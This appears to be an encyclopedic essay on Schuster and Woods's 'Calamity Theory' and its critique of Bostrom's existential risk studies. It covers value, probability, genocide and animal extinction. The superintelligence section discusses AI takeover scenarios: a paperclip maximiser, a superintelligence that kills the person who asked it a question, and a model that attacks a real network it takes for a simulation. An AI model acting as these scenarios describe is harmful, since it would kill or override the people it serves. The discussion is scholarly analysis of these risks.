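# "Calamity Theory": Schuster and Woods's critique of existential risk studies

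## The book and the idea of existential risk

*Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* (2021) is a short book by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods about existential risk studies, an academic field that examines how humanity might die out or suffer a comparable and permanent loss. The possible causes include nuclear war, engineered disease, runaway warming, hostile artificial intelligence and threats nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for many years at Oxford, gave the field its central term and much of its early vocabulary, and Schuster and Woods mostly criticize his work. They agree that extinction deserves study but object to the ideas about value, probability and human life that Bostrom brought to it.

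Schuster and Woods both work in the environmental humanities, which apply literary, historical and philosophical methods to ecological questions. Schuster teaches English at Western University in Ontario. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, he said he had studied animal and human extinction for about a decade and came across Bostrom's papers while trying to read everything on the subject. Woods began in forestry and ecology before moving to literature and philosophy. He taught English at the University of British Columbia when the book appeared and has since moved to McMaster University. Existential risk studies interested him partly because technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn have put millions into the field, and he thinks that studying it is a way to study the ideology of Silicon Valley.

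The University of Minnesota Press published the book in Forerunners, a series of brief, provisional works that the press places "between fresh ideas and finished books". Volumes run roughly 25,000 to 30,000 words, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Apocalypse Always*. *Calamity Theory*, which anyone can read online under an open licence, has 136 small pages. At that length it is an extended essay, and it would be unfair to expect it to survey everything the field has published.

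Schuster and Woods first explain what existential risk is, then present three critiques, one per chapter. "Endgame Philosophy" is about what Bostrom thinks is worth saving. "Probability and Speculation" is about the use of numbers to reason about events that have never happened. They begin "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk" by complaining that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means, although the word is closely associated with a philosophical tradition running from Kierkegaard to Beauvoir and Fanon. The conclusion discusses Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which a posthuman, a being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans, writes back to our century about a happiness that human words cannot describe.

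Schuster summarised the argument in *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University for research on apocalyptic thought. He says Bostrom's method rests on three commitments: utilitarian maximisation (producing as much well-being as possible), planning scenarios by their probability, and advocating transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. Schuster thinks this mixture biases the field towards spectacular disasters with technological remedies. He argues that it neglects the everyday work of building a shared world, and the peoples whose ways of life are already threatened by colonial and racist policies. He also finds it strange to place value on "intelligent life" rather than on human life or all life.

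In the essay, Schuster credits Bostrom with important arguments about how to study any apocalyptic scenario, near or far, and says that Bostrom "certainly has been right" to demand urgent attention to these risks at every level of decision-making.

### What counts as existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper Schuster has in mind, appeared nearly twenty years before the book. In it, Bostrom sorts dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind. Intensity is either endurable or terminal, and a terminal risk kills its targets or cripples them beyond recovery. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global, but humanity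 can endure it. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. He formally defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

That second clause makes the concept much wider than extinction, as Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster show. Two of their names echo the end of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

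- A bang is the sudden extinction of intelligent life, by accident or by design.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form but permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some kind of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or all but vanished.

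Bostrom's definitions of every class except the bang mention posthumanity. By these definitions, a peaceful, healthy world of ordinary humans would have suffered a crunch if they had permanently lost the chance to become posthuman. This is the best textual support Schuster and Woods have for their claim that Bostrom treats the failure of transhumanism as a disaster in its own right. But Schuster overstates the point in the CAPAS essay when he infers that any political tendency that would "forestall or prevent" the advance towards a technological utopia must count as an existential risk. Bostrom requires the loss to be permanent and drastic, so his 2002 scheme classes a stifling global "dark age" as an endurable risk if it ends.

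Bostrom applies the same scheme to history. The world wars, the great epidemics and the Chernobyl accident were tragic for the people they struck, Bostrom writes, but for humankind as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Woods told The Good Robot that such language is offensive even to people whom genocide has not directly touched. In Bostrom's defence, the paper describes a decade-long Nazi-style empire as extremely horrible, states that an endurable risk need not be an acceptable one, and puts genocide in the terminal column. In the grid, genocide differs from an existential risk in the number of people in danger. It is fair to ask whether that difference should settle their relative importance, which cannot be decided from the grid alone.

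Bostrom (2012) later revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the preprint of a 2013 article in the journal Global Policy. The extinction must now be "premature", and the lost potential must be for "desirable" development. The classes become human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Their definitions refer to technological maturity instead of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when it has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Humanity stagnates, in this sense, if it survives but never reaches that state. The revision no longer requires people to change their biology, but it still sets a very demanding standard for success.

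In 2015 the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event "which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, explain that Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought Bostrom's wording handled some cases badly, such as a worldwide totalitarian state that oppresses people for a time and then collapses. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk more plainly as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He refers to humanity where Bostrom refers to intelligent life, but keeps potential as the central idea. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's 2002 version perhaps the most canonical definition to date, and *Extinction of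 the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, still uses his 2013 wording.

### Why extinction outranks other disasters

If potential is what counts, its size matters a great deal, and Bostrom tries to measure it in the 2013 article. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second also prevents all the history that could have followed.

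Bostrom puts a number on that history. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that a billion people at a time can live on it sustainably, and that a normal life lasts about a hundred years. Then:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

That is ten million billion lives. Now suppose that some policy lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. Multiplying the chance by the stake gives:

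10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives

This tiny reduction is worth a hundred million lives in expectation, about as many as the two world wars killed. A reduction ten times larger, one chance in ten million, would match the certain rescue of a billion people. Every other disaster in the grid can kill at most the people alive at the time, and the future population is so much larger that even a tiny probability of losing it outweighs those disasters.

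Bostrom also gives a less cautious estimate, for a future in which civilisation spreads through space and most minds run on computers: 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If that estimate has even a 1 per cent chance of being right, he calculates, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The article's inputs actually yield 10³⁰. The error doesn't change the conclusion, which suggests that the exact figures matter little once they are this large.

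The arithmetic depends on moral premises, which Bostrom states: lives usually have positive value; two similar lives have twice the value of one; and a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. The last premise is the easiest to resist. Beard and Torres cite the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. For someone who agrees with Narveson, most of the 10¹⁶ lives don't count toward the total, and extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it.

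Bostrom draws from the sum a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He presents it as an aid to setting priorities, not an absolute rule, since there are moral ends other than preventing such a catastrophe. He also concedes in a footnote that theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities.

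### The part of the field under criticism

The 2002 paper and the 10¹⁶ sum belong to different stages of the field, which has grown and split since Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Beard and Torres, who both worked in the field, describe three waves of research. They add that later waves did not replace earlier ones and that many scholars have moved between them.

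The earliest wave of existential risk studies was transhumanist. Its members combined a utilitarian aim of maximising future well-being with the hope of a posthuman civilisation, and they traced each catastrophe to a single main cause, such as an asteroid or a badly designed machine. A longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and it drew in money, institutions and many new researchers after 2009. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It does not require transhumanism. Longtermists rely heavily on expected value and on probabilities understood as degrees of belief. The most recent wave studies how systems such as food supplies, governments and ecosystems might fail together, and many of its researchers reject the idea that one should maximise future value. Karin Kuhlemann, for example,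 argues that the field has favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, over slow and messy ones such as soil erosion and biodiversity loss.

*Calamity Theory* is mostly about the transhumanist wave. Woods said on The Good Robot that the book concentrates on this "early model" because the authors wanted to go back to the philosophical roots, and that many people who now work under the same name do something closer to policy-relevant risk analysis. The book also discusses Ord, and with him longtermism, at some length. Its case against transhumanism has less force against a longtermist who has no wish to become posthuman, but its doubts about expected value apply to transhumanists and longtermists alike. Researchers in the systems wave already share several of Schuster and Woods's complaints. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, asks scholars to acknowledge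 their moral and empirical assumptions, diversify their methods and make their judgements more democratic.

Woods argues that the early model is still worth a book because popular lectures and magazine articles continue to present existential risk in its original form, regardless of what specialists now do. Bostrom's definition has also lasted in scholarly writing, which supports this argument. The Future of Humanity Institute, however, closed in April 2024.

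### Reception

The book has received attention mainly in the humanities. Mark Bould, a professor of film and literature, reviewed it for the journal American Literary History. *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory* (Bould, 2023) begins with the ecological crisis already under way: rising carbon dioxide, exhausted soils, melting ice, and governments that spend far more on borders and armies than on the climate. This is close to where Schuster and Woods themselves see the danger. The book's publicity also quotes an unnamed reviewer in ALH Online Review, the same journal's review series, who calls *Calamity Theory* "a slender but essential volume" and praises its grasp of statistical modelling and continental philosophy. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, and a literary journal's praise for the book's grasp of statistics is weak evidence that its critique of probability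 succeeds. A reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective thought the use of existentialism against Bostrom was fruitful, but saw a central irony in the book.

There is no known published reply to Schuster and Woods by Bostrom, Ord or another defender of the early model. Defenders have answered other critics, above all Émile P. Torres, co-author of the history of the three waves and a prominent opponent of longtermism. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, for instance, concedes that Bostrom's argument from minute probabilities is very counterintuitive, but maintains that longtermists do not need it because both the risks and the achievable reductions are probably much larger than it assumes. This response is relevant to the argument in "Probability and Speculation", but it does not address the book's complaint about the word "existential".

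## Intelligence as the thing worth saving

Schuster and Woods's first critique concerns what Bostrom wants to save. They think he has chosen intelligence over people and over living things in general, and that this leads him to play down genocide, colonial conquest and the extinction of animals. Set out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Bostrom defines existential risk by what happens to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential, rather than by what happens to humans or to all living things.
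2. He does not define intelligence, and in practice he treats it as a kind of reasoning that tests can measure.
3. Under his definition, therefore, a disaster is existential only if it wipes out intelligence or permanently stunts it.
4. Genocides, colonial conquests and animal extinctions have done neither.
5. People who set their priorities by the definition will therefore neglect these things or treat them as minor.

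Schuster makes most of these points in the CAPAS essay and on The Good Robot. He and Woods develop the ones about intelligence and AI in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*.

### Intelligent life

Schuster objects that the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could one day describe an AI and no humans. Woods adds that writers in the field sometimes talk of protecting intelligent life, sometimes humans and sometimes civilisation, without explaining how these relate. Bostrom himself switches from intelligent life to humans just after the definition, when he describes the danger as one to "humankind as a whole".

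The difference matters in one of Bostrom's own examples, a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. He lists this as a bang, which by his definition means that intelligent life has gone extinct. But the superintelligence would survive, and it would have originated on Earth and be far more intelligent than the people it killed. Bostrom cannot easily exclude it on the grounds that a machine is not alive, because he elsewhere treats minds copied into computers as possible posthumans. If intelligence were all he wanted to save, he would have no reason to call this outcome a disaster.

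Bostrom makes this clearer in the appendix to the 2002 paper, where he imagines a future in which machine minds copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that spend some of their resources on "hobbies", meaning things we value that don't help them compete, lose ground to minds that spend nothing on hobbies, and may die out. Play is his example of something we value, and he adds that the activities that win out might involve no consciousness. He counts this future as a whimper, and so as an existential disaster, however clever the winners are. Schuster and Woods therefore go too far when they say that intelligence is his highest value. Their complaint in the same chapter, that a chess program that always wins would annul chess as a game, is close to Bostrom's fear of a world without play.

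Schuster and Woods have a stronger case when they say that Bostrom leaves intelligence undefined. His 2002 paper doesn't define it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* does define a superintelligence, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). He leaves "cognitive performance" undefined, but the definition is broad, and Swoboda and colleagues take it to include persuasion and other social skills as well as planning. Schuster wants to add emotional, artistic and social intelligence, which Bostrom could accept as further domains. Schuster also asks why superintelligence could not simply mean caring for the planet and for each other. That would change the subject, because Bostrom uses the word for an ability, and he worries about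 something that has the ability and cares about nobody. If intelligence included care, an uncaring superintelligence would be impossible by definition, but the machine he worries about could still exist under another name.

### Ranking lives

The best support for the complaint about measurable intelligence is a short passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on "dysgenic" pressures, a term from the eugenics movement for the supposed genetic decline of a population. Bostrom suggests that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and notes that in some places such people seem to have fewer children. Over a long period, he writes, we might become a "less brainy but more fertile species". He then gives several reasons not to worry. IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, although it is unclear whether the rise reflects real gains. Parents may soon be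 able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. Human evolution is also too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. Bostrom therefore does not treat it as a serious danger that less intellectually talented people might have more children, but he does list it as a possible route to existential disaster.

Passages like this lend some support to an argument by the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook, which Schuster and Woods cite with approval. In "Lives Worth Living", Colebrook argues that Bostrom identifies humanity with intelligence. The loss of intelligence would then be extinction, while the loss of a people who lacked it would be "merely" genocide. Colebrook thinks that any such standard has a "logic of extinction" at its core, because it must sort lives into better and worse ones. Schuster and Woods add that people who considered themselves more intelligent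 have often used that belief to justify violence and theft, and that Bostrom does not reflect on this history.

The argument is missing a step, because a person can think that a world without intelligence would lack most of what matters and still deny that a clever person's life is worth more than anyone else's. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives gives every life of ordinary length the same weight, whatever the person's abilities. Colebrook's charge applies much better to the dysgenic passage than to this estimate.

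Schuster and Woods only partly agree with Colebrook, who is suspicious of both calculation as such and the existentialist language of care. Heidegger, for instance, also ranked beings when he held that humans have a world, animals are "poor in world" and stones have none. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods answer that nobody, including Colebrook, reasons without some calculation. Institutions that protect rights have to weigh claims against one another. Schuster and Woods would also keep the word "intelligence" and contest Bostrom's meaning of it. This is a sensible position, but it narrows their disagreement with Bostrom. If they accept calculation in assessing existential risks, as they say they do, their objection must be to what he counts and how much he relies on the count.

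Defenders of the field can also give up Bostrom's wording, as the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield does in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. He grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are right but argues that Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's potential, avoids them. Ord also proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before it altered itself or settled much of space. If people chose after this reflection to stay human and remain on Earth, Belfield says, longtermists would not have to call this a loss of potential, since it would be one way of using it. He also says that their argument does not depend on trillions of simulated minds, because it is enough that humanity might last as long as a typical mammal species.

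Belfield wrote the post by March 2021, before *Calamity Theory* came out, so it cannot be a reply to the book. It does weaken the critique of "intelligent life" as applied to Ord, but it has little effect on the other complaints. Ord's definition also excludes past genocides, because they did not destroy humanity's potential, and since it names only humanity, it gives animals no more standing than Bostrom's did.

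### Genocide

In the CAPAS essay, Schuster calls this way of thinking "unnecessarily callous" about mass violence and says that Bostrom classes genocides as "catastrophes" but not as existential risks. The 2002 text differs slightly. Bostrom gives genocide as an example of a local terminal risk, noting that it "happened to several Indian nations", and then gives permanent enslavement as another. He uses the word "catastrophes" in the passage about ripples, where his list of disasters omits genocide, slavery and colonial conquest. This helps Bostrom only slightly, because the list includes the Second World War, during which the Holocaust took place.

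The charge that Bostrom is callous combines three claims: that genocide is less bad than extinction, that it does not end humanity's potential, and that it should get less attention. He could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Bostrom certainly thinks that extinction would be worse, and few people would disagree, since the death of everyone includes the death of every people. His claim after the remark about ripples, that these disasters "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness", is harder to defend. He gives no figures, and the claim is plausible only if the total includes everyone who has lived or might live. His scheme also leaves out intent, which some people think makes genocide a special kind of wrong. An earthquake and a massacre that destroyed the same people would get the same score. This omission seems a better objection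 than the one about tone.

Whether genocide ends humanity's potential depends largely on definition, and past genocides did not, because humanity is still here. Kerry Mackereth, who co-hosts The Good Robot, asked why the famines of the British Empire do not count as existential for the groups that suffered them. Bostrom's definition of "terminal" nearly allows this, since it covers people whose potential to live as they wish has been irreversibly crippled, but he reserves "existential" for cases in which this happens to everyone.

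Later in the episode, Woods cited the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that settlers now fear an apocalypse when Indigenous peoples have been living through one for centuries. Theriault and Mitchell (2020) similarly use Whyte to criticize white Western writers who place the end of the world in the future. Woods concluded that anyone who studies the future should also study this history. This is good advice, and a follower of Bostrom could take it without changing any definitions, because peoples who survived the end of their world are evidence about what survival requires.

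Schuster and Woods's strongest argument is about attention. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and warns against wasting moral effort on "feel-good projects". Part of his reasoning, given in a footnote, is that a million dollars could transform research on existential risk, whereas the same sum spent on world peace would be "like a drop in the ocean". This argument from neglect was strong in 2002, when he could complain that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk, but it has weakened as millions of dollars have reached the field. Bostrom does not call preventing genocide a feel-good project, and he describes peace and international cooperation as worthy goals. Still, a donor who followed his rule would normally help a threatened people only if doing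 so also made humanity safer. This restriction doesn't follow from the badness of extinction alone. People can agree that extinction would be worse and still do more about a genocide under way, because they know who is committing it and whom to help.

Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* addresses this worry from the longtermist side. He argues that future people are the moral equals of present people but have no voice or vote, and that those alive now can exploit them freely. He also says that most longtermists began with a commitment to ending extreme poverty or factory farming and feel torn about the choice, though he offers no evidence about how most of them began. Schuster and Woods care a great deal about consent, so they ought to find his point about voice difficult.

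The ranking could also do practical harm by leading people to disregard consent. Bostrom discusses a country that refuses to regulate self-replicating nanomachines capable of destroying the biosphere. He argues that if persuasion failed, other states would have to use force, but no more than necessary, and perhaps compensate the country's people afterwards. Schuster gave a milder example on The Good Robot. He had heard a well-known scholar of existential risk propose research on making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Schuster said that most such volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that the scholar did not mention asking them. *Democratising Risk* calls the general problem "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do humanity more harm than good.

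### Animal extinction

Schuster told The Good Robot that few people in existential risk studies mention animal extinction, although it is the obvious place to learn how extinction works. Bostrom does mention it, but mostly as evidence. He notes that about 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and he uses the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs to gauge the danger to humans. He classes threats to biodiversity as endurable risks, and he leaves biodiversity loss off his list of bangs because he thinks it too unlikely to cause human extinction. So the charge that animals count only through their effect on intelligent life is accurate for Bostrom's paper.

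Schuster and Woods rely on Winona LaDuke, an Ojibwe writer and activist, for the link between animals and people. As Schuster puts LaDuke's argument, no animal extinction occurs without some form of human oppression alongside it. This cannot be true of every extinction, since nearly all happened before humans existed. LaDuke's own wording, quoted in *Writing the Ecocide-Genocide Knot*, an essay for the art exhibition documenta 14, is more careful. LaDuke describes a "direct relationship" between the loss of cultural diversity and the loss of biodiversity, and says that wherever Indigenous peoples remain, there is a corresponding enclave of biodiversity. If that is right, driving people off their land also removes the species that lived there with them, and a scheme that classifies genocide and biodiversity loss separately will miss the connection.

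Schuster says that threats to humans increase when animals disappear. Bostrom could accept this argument for taking animals more seriously and simply revise an estimate. Schuster and Woods also believe that other species matter for their own sake, and no estimate will settle that disagreement. But even a field centred on animal extinction might not satisfy them. Theriault and Mitchell complain that popular accounts of mass extinction also tend to hide the part that racism and colonialism played in it.

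### Superintelligence

Schuster and Woods call Bostrom's analyses of dangerous AI "lengthy and astute", but they object to the larger plan in which AI appears. Woods says superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem" because it might kill us all, yet becoming something like it is how we are supposed to fulfil our potential.

Bostrom says as much in the 2002 paper, and gives a reason for wanting superintelligence early. He supposes that both superintelligence and dangerous nanotechnology will arrive at some point. If superintelligence comes first, people who survive its dangers can use it to build defences against nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its dangers without that help and then face those of superintelligence, which nanotechnology does little to reduce. The argument is consistent, but it assumes that superintelligence is coming "no matter what" and that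 waiting would not make it safer. Belfield shares the assumption that technology in general is hard or impossible to stop, and admits that people may reasonably question it.

Schuster and Woods also discuss value alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what humans value or intend. They observe that humans disagree about morality, so it is unclear which values a machine should have. This is a real difficulty, though people who disagree about most things can still agree that a machine should not kill them. They also point out that humans have never aligned their values with those of animals, and that researchers worry much more about machines. Schuster suggests studying our conflicts with animals to understand those we might have with AI. The comparison is good, and it supports Bostrom. Humans wiped out many species without hating them, simply because they wanted something else more.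 Schuster and Woods themselves report that many researchers fear this kind of indifference from a superintelligence.

Schuster and Woods are less convincing about Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips that turns the whole Earth, people included, into paperclips. They call it a "capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program such a machine. The question resembles Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, which is "don't build one." But nobody in the story wants the outcome. In an earlier version, from the 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. That version involves no market, but the danger is the same. The remark about capitalism makes more sense as a comment on who builds AI and why. Schuster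 and Woods note that companies do nearly all the near-term work and do not answer to the public.

Those companies are also part of why Schuster and Woods predict unequal access. They argue that no technology has ever reached everyone equally, and that the first group to build a superintelligence might dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom agrees about the danger. He describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own peculiar values on the world, an outcome he classes as a shriek. They disagree about the remedy. Transhumanists want enhancement technology to be widely available, but Schuster and Woods reply that wide availability doesn't give people a democratic say in whether to build it.

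Finally, they cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers will never achieve general intelligence without what Heidegger called being-in-the-world. A person is always already involved in a situation, and some things in it matter to them before they start reasoning. On this view, computers lack that involvement. The argument is hard to use as reassurance, because systems that supposedly lack a world have recently improved fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR warns that the margins of error are still very wide, and it had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A follower of Dreyfus can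 also deny that success on such tasks amounts to general intelligence.

A machine might also do great harm without general intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe an AI system for designing medicines that researchers found they could easily repurpose to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Someone would have to misuse such a system, so the example doesn't support the paperclip scenario, which Schuster and Woods say may be "unlikely or impossible". But a system that acts on its own could be dangerous because it lacks being-in-the-world. If a model mistook a real computer network for a simulation and attacked it, it would do real damage because it had failed to grasp its situation, as Dreyfus would expect.

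### The distraction argument

A more common complaint is that talk of AI causing extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from popular media. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Its second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

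They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort cleaning biased training data. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

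Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe. In the second experiment, those who read the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for multiple tests and did not appear in the larger third experiment.

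The result is limited because it comes from only a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it counts against a simple account of individual readers but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The paper also reports the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

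Swoboda and colleagues, like Hoes and Gilardi, studied whether worry about extinction from AI crowds out worry about AI's present harms. Neither group set out to answer *Calamity Theory*, and Schuster and Woods are mainly concerned with colonial violence, racism and the loss of species. Testing their version of the distraction argument would require asking what donors and research institutes would have funded if Bostrom had never written about existential risk.

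## Probability, possibility and the far future

Bostrom's ranking of disasters depends on how probable they are as well as what is at stake, and Schuster and Woods's second critique is about where the probabilities come from. Schuster and Woods write that "rational" in this field means quantification and calculation, including the probability theory that insurers use. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because many similar houses have burned, but humanity has never died out. Schuster and Woods also think the field is careless about the difference between the unlikely and the impossible. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, looking back on the chapter "Probability and Speculation", they call this "undertheorized difference" a fundamental feature of existential risk.

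### One in six

The field's best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Ord compares this to "Russian roulette", a phrase that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Ord puts the risk from AI that does not share human values at about 1 in 10, and the risk from all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only about 1 in 10,000. On these figures, the risk from human activity is more than 1,600 times the natural risk.

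Woods said on The Good Robot that some people give AI a one in six chance of driving humans extinct this century. He misremembered Ord's estimate, which covers every cause and includes catastrophes that people would survive.

Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". On this reading, the difference between 1 in 6 and 1 in 8 is not meaningful, though the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 is. Thorstad also cites a 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. This is close to Ord's figure but only weakly confirms it, because Ord was a colleague of the researchers who reported the survey.

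### Frequencies and degrees of belief

"Probability" can mean how often something happens in a long run of similar cases (a frequency) or how confident a person is (a degree of belief). Confidence can be measured, for instance, by the betting odds the person would consider fair. Schuster and Woods's point about insurance is mainly about frequencies.

Even for frequencies, the objection that human extinction has no precedent does not hold for every risk. In The Conversation's *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute reasons that a typical mammal species lasts a few million years, so the natural risk of extinction is on the order of one in a million per year. That is 1 in 10,000 per century, the same as Ord's total for natural risks. The precedent here is the extinction of other species, which is the evidence Schuster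 accuses the field of neglecting. But the fossil record cannot support Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, because no other mammal has built a nuclear weapon or a computer.

Ord's figure for AI is a degree of belief, and a person can have one about an event that has never happened. The lack of precedent therefore doesn't make the number meaningless, but it does make it very hard to check. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred ordinary events a 10 per cent chance, we can wait and see whether about ten occur. Nobody could do this with extinction. On the FUTURES Podcast episode *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, the historian Thomas Moynihan describes extinction as the end of "all ability to retrospect". Researchers in the field concede much of this. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* describes quantifying these risks as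 "speculative and reliant on new and creative methods".

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks we have to use such numbers anyway. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed fears about AI, rather than to *Calamity Theory*, but he addresses the same objection. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Risk analysts often have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, he says, and there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice.

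His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Neither group had a large statistical trial to rely on. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were about right.

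This is a good reply to people who refuse to estimate unprecedented risks, but a weaker defence of any particular estimate. The engineers had helped to design the part that failed, and Price admits that expertise is much less clear-cut for AI. The shuttle also kept flying until its record showed who was right, whereas Ord's readers have no such record to help them choose between his 1 in 10 and someone else's 1 in 10,000. By Price's principle they should take the risk seriously in either case, which may be all a government needs to begin work, but the principle can't be used to work out how much they should give up to reduce it.

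### Unlikely or impossible

The line between unlikely and impossible matters so much because an impossible outcome adds nothing to an expected value, however large the stake, while an outcome with one chance in a trillion can dominate it if the stake is large enough. Yet no run of uneventful years can show whether an event is impossible or merely rare, and imagining the event clearly does not show that it could happen.

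A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gives an example of what worries Schuster and Woods. He supposes that people might one day find a system in which each fixed addition of energy doubles the number of happy minds. He would not bet on it, but it is "not impossible", so he considers odds of one in a trillion and concludes that the expected number of future people is far above even Bostrom's 10⁵². Because he cannot rule the system out, he gives it an arbitrary probability, and his conclusion depends on that probability.

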